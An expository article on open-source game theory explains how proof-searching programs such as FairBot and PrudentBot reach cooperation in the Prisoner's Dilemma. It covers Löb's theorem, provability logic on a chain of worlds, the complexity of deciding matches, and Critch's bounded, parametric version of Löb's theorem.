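# Whether agents can verify each other's reasoning with limited computation

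## What does it mean for one program to verify another?

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Its best-known result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two self-interested players ordinarily both do badly. If each player is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one, then both cooperate, even if they meet only once and nobody enforces a deal between them. The first proofs of this result let the programs search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Whether software agents could ever use proof as a basis for trust depends on how much of the result still holds when the search is limited, which is a question for mathematical logic and complexity theory.

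### The game and its open-source version

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment on it in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row:

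| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns one more point whatever the other player does, and it lowers the other player's score by two. Both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

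In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and must halt and return C or D. The simplest programs ignore the input. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, so the bad outcome of the original game remains. Tennenholtz found a better equilibrium using an idea he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. His program compares the two submitted files, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Later papers call this program CliqueBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*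 (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the same trick to earlier work by Howard and McAfee.

Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Each earns 2 when both submit CliqueBot. If one player submits anything else, the files differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects, and nobody earns more than 1 against a defector. In the original game, a player could switch to defection without changing the other's move, but here the switch is visible in the code and the other program defects in response. Tennenholtz extended the construction to every finite game, showing that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could limit that player to.

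### From matching text to proving behaviour

CliqueBot defects against any program whose source code differs from its own, even if the two behave identically. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two copies defect against each other. A CliqueBot written in Python also defects against one written in C++. Someone could give the program a list of approved opponents, but they would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could work this out for themselves.

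The trouble is that CliqueBot compares text, when what matters to its owner is behaviour. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is a natural remedy, though two programs that simply simulate each other never finish, and simulation needs an extra device to break the loop. The other remedy is proof. FairBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects:

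```
def FairBot(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(FairBot(k)) = C"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Papers also call this program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", or DupocBot(k). The code can refer to itself because a standard programming technique lets a program contain a description of its own text.

A formal proof is a list of lines in a fixed symbolic language. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and the last line is the statement proved. The axioms and rules together make up a proof system, S, which is usually Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) or an extension of it. Numbers can encode any text, including source code and the record of a computation, so S can express statements about programs, such as "this program, given that input, returns C".

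Checking a proof takes no insight because the rules are mechanical. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a brute-force `proof_search` that goes through every string of at most k characters in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker. There are finitely many such strings, so the search always ends. The number k is the program's proof budget. It is measured in characters rather than lines because a single line could be too long to fit on any physical computer.

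The budget k affects what FairBot(k) does even against the simplest opponents. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, yet FairBot(k) defects against it if k is too small to hold a proof that it cooperates. Ten characters, for example, are too few to prove anything of interest. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be enough in any reasonable proof language to prove the equally simple fact that DefectBot defects.

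### Provability from outside and from inside

Programs that reason about each other's proofs need a way to refer to proofs. A proof is a text that a number can encode, so S can express claims about what S proves. The sentence □φ means "φ has a proof in S", and □_k φ means "φ has a proof in S of at most k symbols". Both are sentences of arithmetic and can appear as lines in a proof.

The existence of a short proof of φ is a fact about S that a person or program can observe from outside by producing the proof. The sentence □_k φ expresses this fact inside S, and is true exactly when φ has a proof of at most k symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the fact and the sentence, because arguments in this field go wrong when they treat one as the other. A true sentence may have no proof in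 S, or only a long one. FairBot(k) acts on proofs it has found, so a truth with no proof within the budget has no effect on it.

The link in the other direction is soundness. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. Peano Arithmetic has this property, since its axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules lead from truths only to truths. Soundness is all one needs to show that FairBot(k) is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it:

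1. If FairBot(k) cooperates, its search has found a proof in S that the opponent cooperates with it.
2. S is sound, so the opponent does cooperate with it.

This holds at every budget and against every opponent. Against DefectBot, for example, the statement FairBot(k) needs to prove is false, so no proof of it exists at any length, and the search fails. The argument would not hold if S were unsound, if the proof checker had a bug, or if the opponent ran different code from the code it displayed. Even a FairBot with a budget of zero is safe, because it never finds a proof and always defects. The harder question is whether FairBots can cooperate with each other.

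### What happens when FairBot meets FairBot

When two copies of FairBot(k) with a very large k play each other, each returns C only after finding a proof that the other returns C. A proof of cooperation would therefore seem to require a proof that the opponent finds a proof, which would require a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on without end. No finite text could contain all of these proofs, so it seems that both searches should end without a proof and both programs should defect.

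Critch and colleagues put the question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. Critch had earlier reported that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had watched try the question, including himself, got it wrong at first.

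They were wrong because of a theorem from 1955. The logician Leon Henkin had asked what one can conclude about a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Martin Löb's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, was a surprise. Löb's theorem covers any system S that includes Peano Arithmetic:

> If S proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then S proves φ.

Löb's theorem states that if S proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ is provable in S, then S proves φ. So S can prove □φ → φ only for sentences it already proves, even though the implication is true for every φ if everything S proves is true. If φ is 0 = 1, proving □φ → φ amounts to proving that S is consistent, and by Löb's theorem S would then also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

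For most sentences φ, then, S cannot get from "φ is provable" to φ. Two FairBots are an exception because their source code supplies this step. A FairBot with no limit on proof length cooperates if any proof exists that its opponent cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two such FairBots cooperate with each other, and Barasz and colleagues give the argument in a form that treats the two programs as separate pieces of code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

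1. S proves □A → B. This is just a reading of FairBot 2's code: if there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 cooperates.
2. S proves □B → A, from FairBot 1's code.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So S proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Chaining these together, S proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B".

A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists. Each program, working through proofs in order, reaches one after finitely many steps and returns C.

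The argument relies on Löb's theorem, whose proof avoids the regress as follows. Write φ for "A and B". The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, provides a sentence Ψ that S proves equivalent to □Ψ → φ. Roughly, Ψ means "if this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate". Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then S proves the equivalent statement □Ψ → φ. S also proves □Ψ, since it can verify any particular proof, and together these give a proof of φ. S can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so S proves □Ψ → □φ. The programs' code gives □φ → φ, so S proves □Ψ → φ. This is equivalent to Ψ, so S proves Ψ. S therefore proves □Ψ as well, and φ follows.

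The argument avoids an infinite regress of proofs about proofs because it refers to a proof of Ψ without containing a copy of one. The deepest nesting it needs is the fact that a provable sentence is provably provable. People who guess defection are right that no proof could spell out the whole regress, but they overlook that a proof can avoid it by referring to itself. Each step still uses symbols, and the bounded Löb theorem, a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, has to account for them.

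Two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though mutual defection seems just as self-consistent, because FairBot searches only for a proof of cooperation. Finding one makes it cooperate, but nothing in its code makes it defect when defection is provable. To get from "defection is provable" to defection, S would have to prove that cooperation is not provable, which would require proving its own consistency. Critch and colleagues study the reverse program, CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Although CUPOD(k) sounds friendlier than FairBot, two copies of it defect against each other for large k, by the same kind of argument.

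Two FairBots that cooperate are also in program equilibrium. Each earns 2, and a player could earn 3 only by exploiting a FairBot, which soundness excludes. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots do not need matching text to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that they can be written in different programming languages, or search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems share a core strong enough to carry out the argument.

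### Four questions inside "feasible"

The FairBot of this argument cannot enter an open-source game, because against DefectBot it would search forever for a proof that does not exist. Barasz and colleagues treat such players as idealised "modal agents", which are logical formulas rather than running programs. A FairBot that has to return an answer needs a limit on its computation, and with such a limit, the question of whether two programs can feasibly verify each other has several possible meanings.

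Verification can mean that a proof of at most k symbols exists. Whether one exists depends only on the two programs and on S, not on computing speed. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of some length. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats how large k must be for two FairBots as an open problem and asks for an explicit number in some specific system.

A proof can also exist but be impractical to find. The alphabetical search takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues' sample code builds its strings from 100 printable characters, so there are 10^200 strings of length 100, and an interesting proof is unlikely to be that short. They observe that the theorem holds for any search order. If the programmers put the right proof first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second.

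That shortcut works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Critch and colleagues note that in realistic proof systems, the time to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. A program that receives a proof from its opponent, or from anyone else, can check it without trusting the sender or searching for a proof itself. But it must still read the whole proof, so an astronomically long proof is impractical to check even if each line is easy.

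Finally, a program may need to prove that a statement has no short proof. Suppose an opponent cooperates by default and defects only if its own search, with budget k, finds a proof of some statement φ. If no such proof exists, the opponent cooperates, but FairBot(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove that the opponent will. For that, it needs a proof that the opponent's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing the existence of such a proof with the claim that φ has no short proof, which may be true without anybody having shown it, or with the claim that φ is refutable. For a fixed k, S can always prove that a failed search fails, because there are only finitely many strings to rule out. But a proof that rules them out one at a time is vastly longer than k symbols, and FairBot(k) considers only proofs of at most k symbols.

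## How hard is the problem when proofs may have any length?

Nobody can run a FairBot with no limit on its proof search, but its action is still mathematically well defined, because a proof that its opponent cooperates either exists or does not. For a broad family of such agents, a computer can quickly work out what they would do without searching for proofs.

### Agents as formulas

Barasz and colleagues replace each program with a formula of Peano Arithmetic (PA) that has one blank, for the opponent's source code. Filling the blank in agent X with the code of agent Y gives a statement about whole numbers. X cooperates with Y if the statement is true and defects if it is false. FairBot becomes the formula "PA proves that this opponent cooperates with me". Nothing in this definition has to run or halt. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) describe the same agents in a later workshop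 version, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. There, the agents are programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a statement has a proof.

The agents can also use systems stronger than PA. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but adding the statement that PA is consistent as an axiom gives a stronger system, PA+1. Adding the statement that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and so on. Every system in this sequence is sound because each new axiom is true.

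A modal agent is a formula whose truth depends only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. The formula can mention how the opponent acts against the agent itself and how it acts against certain simpler modal agents. An agent that mentions no others has rank 0, and an agent of higher rank can mention only agents of lower rank, so the references always come to an end. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and ⊤ for a trivial truth. Three agents of rank 0 are then:

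- CooperateBot: CB(X) ↔ ⊤
- DefectBot: DB(X) ↔ ⊥
- FairBot: FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

A modal agent's definition can mention the opponent only inside a □, so the agent responds to what can be proved about its opponent, not directly to the opponent's move. Without this rule, one could define an agent that does the opposite of its opponent and another that copies its opponent. If these two played each other, no pair of moves would satisfy both definitions.

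CliqueBot, which compares text, is not a modal agent. If PA proves that two opponents behave identically, a modal agent treats them identically.

### Provability logic on a chain of worlds

Gödel-Löb provability logic, or GL, keeps only the part of arithmetic that these agents use. Its formulas contain ⊥, □, ordinary connectives such as "and" and "not", and variables that stand for arbitrary statements. To ordinary propositional logic it adds two axioms and a rule:

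- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This is Löb's theorem written as a formula.
- From φ, infer □φ. Whatever GL proves is also provably provable.

*A primer on provability logic* explains that this short list is complete in the sense that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence formed by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic.

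We can also determine what GL proves by evaluating formulas at "possible worlds" instead of deriving them from the axioms. Each world sees certain others, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world it sees. For GL, the relevant collections of worlds are finite, no world sees itself, and a world that sees a second world also sees everything the second one sees. GL proves a formula exactly when the formula holds at every world of every such collection. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2023) checked this equivalence in a proof assistant in *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*.

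For formulas without variables, a single chain of worlds is enough. The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every earlier world.

World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every formula of the form □φ holds there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ is false at world 0. The formula □□⊥ holds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 on. Each further box delays the failure by one world.

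Each world in these patterns represents a supposition about arithmetic. At world 0, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on up the tower. All these suppositions are false, since every system in the tower is consistent, so the true value of a variable-free formula is the value it settles on as one moves up the chain. PA proves the formula if it holds at every world, and PA+n proves it if it holds at every world from n onwards.

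On the chain, Löb's theorem is just induction. Suppose □φ → φ holds at every world. World 0 has no earlier worlds, so □φ holds there, and therefore so does φ. The only world earlier than world 1 is world 0, where φ holds, so □φ and therefore φ hold at world 1. The same step works at every later world, so φ holds everywhere.

### PrudentBot and the stronger system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, but it would earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a failing, because anything that does not react to predictions of an agent's behaviour can count as a CooperateBot. When announcing the work, co-author LaVictoire gave the example of a rock that happens not to fall on anyone, to which an agent owes no concessions. The group wanted an agent that exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

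Their solution, PrudentBot, cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The requirement about DefectBot screens out opponents that cooperate with everyone. It uses PA+1 because PA is too weak to prove that even FairBot passes. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that there is no such proof. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Ruling out such a proof amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do and PA+1 includes as an axiom.

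GL has no separate symbol for provability in PA+1, but it does not need one. PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then φ", and ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. PrudentBot's definition is therefore

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

PrudentBot has rank 1 because it mentions DefectBot, basing its decision partly on how its opponent would play against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that no rank-0 agent can provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. Since the agent considers only how its opponent treats it, it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

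*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that tries to avoid the hypothetical match. It defects if a weak proof system proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if only a stronger system proves it, and otherwise defects. This agent exploits CooperateBot, but a commenter pointed out that if the weak system is PA, the agent and a FairBot that uses PA defect against each other, because FairBot cannot prove that the agent's search in PA fails.

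### Working out matches by hand

We can settle a match by evaluating both agents' definitions at world 0, then world 1, and so on. The agents mention each other only inside boxes, so their moves at each world depend only on their moves at earlier worlds, and the evaluation is not circular.

**FairBot against FairBot.** Let A mean that FairBot 1 cooperates and B mean that FairBot 2 cooperates. The bots' definitions are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

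1. At world 0 there are no earlier worlds, so □A and □B both hold. Both agents cooperate.
2. At world 1, both cooperated at world 0, so □A and □B still hold. Both cooperate.
3. At every later world, both have cooperated at all earlier worlds, so both cooperate.

The outcome is mutual cooperation. Since A and B hold at every world, PA proves both.

**FairBot against DefectBot.** DefectBot defects at every world. FairBot cooperates if DefectBot cooperated at all earlier worlds.

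1. At world 0 the condition holds automatically, so FairBot cooperates.
2. At world 1 it fails, because DefectBot defected at world 0. FairBot defects.
3. DefectBot's defection at world 0 remains among the earlier worlds forever, so FairBot always defects from here on.

The outcome is mutual defection. FairBot cooperates at world 0 only because that world represents the false supposition that PA proves everything. But because of that world, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, while PA+1 can.

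**PrudentBot against FairBot.** FairBot cooperates if PrudentBot cooperated at all earlier worlds. PrudentBot cooperates if FairBot cooperated with it at all earlier worlds and defected against DefectBot at every earlier world where PA is consistent. The previous match shows how FairBot behaves against DefectBot.

1. At world 0, all the conditions hold automatically. Both cooperate.
2. At world 1, both cooperated at world 0. FairBot also cooperated with DefectBot there, but PA counts as inconsistent at world 0, so PrudentBot's test ignores it. Both cooperate.
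3. At world 2, the test covers world 1, where PA is consistent and FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot passes, and both cooperate.
4. Nothing changes at later worlds.

This result would not hold if the test ran in PA instead of PA+1. FairBot would then fail the test because it cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so PrudentBot would defect from world 1 on and FairBot from world 2 on. The table shows this match and four others. The first letter in each cell is the move of the agent named first.

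| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot testing in PA, FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |

PA+1 is not always strong enough for PrudentBot's test of whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* considers an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it. The agent cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, and PrudentBot's test leaves out only world 0, so the agent fails. When the agent plays PrudentBot, both defect from world 4 onward.

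Barasz and colleagues note that a PrudentBot that runs its test in a much stronger system, such as PA+100, can cooperate with more opponents without becoming less safe. The same change helps PrudentBots built on different systems cooperate with each other. In the discussion below the announcement, LaVictoire explained that two of them cooperate only if each one's testing system can prove the consistency of the system in which the other looks for cooperation. A PrudentBot that looks for cooperation in PA and runs its test in PA+1 therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2 for the same steps.

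### GL is hard in general

These matches took a few lines each, but deciding what GL proves is hard in general. The problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. The known algorithms for such problems take exponential time on their hardest inputs.

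The result for GL grew out of work by Richard Ladner. In 1977, Ladner gave polynomial-space decision procedures for the most common modal logics and proved their decision problems PSPACE-complete, as Švejdar (2003) recounts in *On the Polynomial-Space Completeness of Intuitionistic Propositional Logic*. Ladner's theorem covers K, T and S4, which differ in their assumptions about which worlds are accessible from which. It does not cover GL, but *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (Pakhomov, 2013) describes the extension to GL as easy.

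Finding out whether a formula with variables can fail may require examining a tree of worlds in which the variables take different values on different branches. The problem is hard because this tree, though it need not be deep, can have exponentially many branches. An algorithm can examine the branches one at a time and reuse its memory, so polynomial memory is enough even when the running time is exponential.

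Limiting the number of variables helps only at the very end. The exact results for GL are:

- **Any number of variables:** deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete.
- **One variable:** the problem is still PSPACE-complete. Chagrov and Rybakov (2002) proved this in *How Many Variables Does One Need to Prove PSPACE-hardness of Modal Logics*. Švejdar also proved it, in a 2003 article listed on PhilArchive, *The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom*.
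- **No variables:** an algorithm can decide the problem in polynomial time, which is another result of Chagrov and Rybakov.

In *Константные формулы в модальных логиках* ("Constant formulas in modal logics"), Rybakov and Chagrov proved that deciding variable-free formulas remains PSPACE-complete in K and in K4, which is GL without Löb's axiom. The drop in difficulty at zero variables therefore does not occur in every modal logic.

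In GL, unlike in K, a variable-free formula cannot detect branching. The height of a world is the length of the longest path down from it. In GL, a world of height 5 sees every world below it on that path, so it sees worlds of heights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and none of height 5 or more. Variable-free formulas therefore cannot distinguish between worlds of height 5, and one chain can stand in for every possible tree. In K, a world of height 5 may see a world of height 4 without seeing any of height 3, so worlds of equal height can differ, and formulas can use these differences to describe complicated trees.

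Variable-free formulas can also become hard to decide if the logic gains more expressive operators. Japaridze's logic GLP has an infinite series of boxes for stronger and stronger notions of provability. Pakhomov proved that deciding its variable-free formulas is PSPACE-complete, although the problem takes only polynomial time for any fixed finite number of boxes. In *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, Bou and Joosten (2020) proved that deciding variable-free formulas is PSPACE-hard for interpretability logic, which can also express that one theory can be translated into another. PrudentBot's use of PA+1 doesn't make the problem harder in this way, because GL can already express it.

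### Why matches fall in the easy class

Each modal agent's definition contains variables for its opponent's behaviour, but these disappear once the opponent is fixed. The fixed point theorem for GL guarantees that a definition in which a statement refers to itself only inside boxes has a solution that does not refer to itself, and that all solutions are provably equivalent. Barasz and colleagues use this theorem to show that for any two modal agents X and Y, PA proves X(Y) equivalent to a variable-free formula of GL. This formula is ⊤ when FairBot plays itself and □⊥ when it plays DefectBot.

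This reduction alone does not guarantee a fast algorithm, because substituting formulas into one another can make the variable-free formula far longer than the original definitions. Evaluating the definitions world by world avoids the problem, and a short argument bounds the number of worlds.

All the boxed formulas in the definitions hold at world 0. Once one fails, it fails at every later world, because the earlier world that made it fail also precedes those worlds. Each boxed formula can therefore change only once. The set of boxed formulas that hold at one world determines the set that holds at the next, so if two consecutive worlds have the same set, every later world has it too. With m boxed formulas there can be at most m changes, so the match settles by world m.

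The outcome of one match can depend on others, as when PrudentBot's test depended on FairBot's behaviour against DefectBot. Suppose each player's definition involves ten agents, counting the player itself, and each set of ten definitions contains 1,000 symbols and 100 boxes in total. The algorithm then needs at most 100 pairings. Each definition appears in ten of them, so the equations have 20,000 symbols and 2,000 boxes altogether. The matches all settle by world 2,000, and evaluating 20,000 symbols at each of 2,001 worlds takes about 40 million elementary steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second or less. In general, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the total length of the equations.

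Some agents take many worlds to settle. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot(K), which defects at worlds 0 to K regardless of its opponent and then acts like FairBot. Each modal agent that defects against DefectBot has its own threshold for K, above which it fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot(K). This happens because WaitFairBot(K) acts just like DefectBot in the early worlds, so its opponent is already defecting by the time it is ready to cooperate. Computing the outcome is still easy, since the number of worlds grows only in proportion to K.

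The method requires each agent to mention only finitely many others, all of lower rank. *Infinite modal combat* describes an infinite family of agents in which each one refers to the next, so there is no simplest member to start from. No general shortcut can settle matches between such agents. For example, one of them cooperates with itself only if it can prove the Collatz conjecture, which states that a certain simple procedure reaches 1 from every positive whole number.

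### A program that settles matches

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that computes the outcome of a match between two modal agents. LaVictoire and colleagues report that the program is efficient, and they used it to check the results in their paper. *A primer on provability logic* notes that GL is PSPACE-complete but that the program was still fast enough for all the paper's examples.

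According to LaVictoire's announcement, the program also helped the group find PrudentBot. Before they had the program, their best candidate for a prudent agent was Masquerade, which did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

While the announcement was being discussed, a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament was under way for programs that could read each other's source code. LaVictoire wouldn't have entered an agent that searches through proofs, because it would always run out of time before finding the proof of mutual cooperation. LaVictoire suggested instead a program that first checks whether its opponent is written in a standard format for modal agents and, if so, evaluates the match on the chain of worlds. Alternatively, the organisers could accept formulas as entries and do the evaluation themselves. Either scheme would allow Löbian cooperation with little computation, but only among entrants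 who agree on the format in advance. The agents would therefore again rely partly on recognising text, as CliqueBot does, although agents in the same format can still have quite different definitions.

### Outcomes without proof lengths

The chain of worlds shows whether two agents cooperate and which systems in the tower can prove it, but not how long the proofs are. In GL, □φ means that a proof of some length exists, so the evaluation comes out the same however long the shortest proof is. The number of worlds before a match settles doesn't indicate proof length either. Two FairBots cooperate from world 0, but a FairBot(k) with too small a budget still defects against its own copy.

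Barasz and colleagues call their move from programs to logical formulas a "bait-and-switch". They defend it by arguing that logicians already have versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, so with suitable parameters all their theorems should hold for programs that halt. Critch and colleagues credit the 2014 paper with a finite-time method for settling matches between physically impossible agents, but they consider it unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to give every modal agent a bounded version. FairBot needs only proofs that something is provable, while PrudentBot also needs a proof that another agent's search finds nothing. PA+1 adds a single axiom for this purpose, but that axiom doesn't establish how long such a proof would be for a bounded search.

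## Does the argument survive a limit on proof length?

Two copies of FairBot(k) do cooperate once k is large enough, but the obvious way of adapting Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length fails. The adapted theorem would be that if S proves □_k φ → φ for some k, then S proves φ. This would make every sentence provable, including 0 = 1, because S proves □_k φ → φ for every fixed sentence φ and every fixed k. Only finitely many strings have at most k symbols, and S can prove whether each one is a proof of φ. If one of them is, then S proves φ, and the implication follows. If none of them is, S proves that □_k φ is false, and the implication again follows.

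A short argument from FairBot's source code proves, for every budget k at once, that FairBot cooperates if a proof of cooperation fits within the budget. The bounded Löb theorem starts from a single proof of this kind, which case-by-case checking does not supply.

### Why earlier results were not enough

Vladimir Slepnev, under the name cousin_it, had posted arguments about programs with limited proof searches on the forum LessWrong. Several people told Critch that they expected bounded FairBots to cooperate, but Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof. In the blog post that announced the theorem, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch admitted to being somewhat suspicious, since "sometimes, things are hard to write up because they're false."

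The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied proof lengths for statements such as "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Critch explains in the same post that he could have proved the result fairly quickly by citing Pudlák, except for one "glitch": the agents often refer to the lengths of the proofs written about them. For example, the sentence "FairBot(1000) cooperates with FairBot(1000)" contains the number 1000, which is also the limit on the length of its proof. Raising the limit to 2000 produces a sentence about a different program, FairBot(2000), so one cannot keep a single sentence φ fixed and allow longer proofs until one fits.

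Critch therefore needed a theorem about a family of sentences, one for each k, in which k appears both in the sentence and in the limit on its proof. This is the meaning of "parametric" in the paper's title, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Critch posted the preprint in February 2016 and had revised it four times by August. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the final version in 2019.

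### The bounded Löb theorem

The theorem depends on how efficiently S can reason about its own proofs. Suppose φ has a proof of ℓ symbols. Then □_ℓ φ is true, and S can prove it by describing the proof of φ and checking that each line follows the rules. This second proof is usually longer than the first. The proof expansion function E bounds its length. If φ has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, then □_ℓ φ has a proof of at most E(ℓ) symbols.

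Write lg k for the number of binary digits in k, and p[k] for a formula with one variable, k. Let f(k) be the proof budget, which may differ from k itself. Critch's theorem is then:

> Let f be a computable function that outgrows E(c lg k) for every constant c. If, for some number k₁, S proves "for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p[k] → p[k]", then, for some number k₂, S proves "for all k > k₂, p[k]".

Here "outgrows" means that f(k) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of the other quantity. The hypothesis has the same form as in Löb's theorem, except that the box now has a limit on proof length. Unlike the false guess, it requires a single proof that covers all large k. If p[k] were 0 = 1, that proof would show that no proof in S, of any length, reaches a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof.

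The growth condition involves lg k because any sentence about FairBot(k) has to include the number k, which takes about lg k symbols. The proofs in the argument are therefore at least that long, and S has to confirm some of them. If E is linear, for example if each confirmation is at most ten times as long as the original proof, then E(c lg k) is only a multiple of lg k. A budget of k easily meets the condition, and √k would too. If E were exponential, with E(ℓ) = 2^ℓ, then E(c lg k) would be roughly k^c, and a budget of k would not meet it. The theorem would still cover a program with a parameter k and a budget of, say, 2^k, but not FairBot(k) as usually written.

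### The proof, with lengths attached

The proof follows the unbounded argument while counting symbols. It uses a second, smaller budget g(k), which must grow faster than lg k while E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). When E is a polynomial and f(k) = k, g(k) = (lg k)² works. Below, c is a constant that may increase from one step to the next but does not depend on k.

1. The diagonal lemma also works for formulas with a parameter. It provides a formula Ψ[k] for which S proves, for all k, that Ψ[k] is equivalent to □_g(k) Ψ[k] → p[k]. Roughly, Ψ[k] means "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]". One proof covers every k, so its length is constant.
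2. To obtain the equivalence for a particular k, S adds a line with the digits of k in place of the variable. This costs about lg k symbols for each place where k occurs. S can verify that this always works. It therefore proves that, for every k, the sentence Ψ[k] → (□_g(k) Ψ[k] → p[k]) has a proof of at most c lg k symbols.
3. Now suppose, within S, that Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. A proof of "X implies Y" and a proof of X combine into a proof of Y with one extra line, which Critch counts as a constant cost. The sentence □_g(k) Ψ[k] → p[k] therefore has a proof of at most g(k) + c lg k symbols.
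4. S can also confirm the supposed proof of Ψ[k]. The sentence □_g(k) Ψ[k] then has a proof of at most E(g(k)) symbols. This step is called bounded inner necessitation. It is "inner" because S itself must prove that such a confirmation exists whenever the original proof does.
5. Combining steps 3 and 4 gives a proof of p[k] with at most g(k) + E(g(k)) + c lg k symbols.
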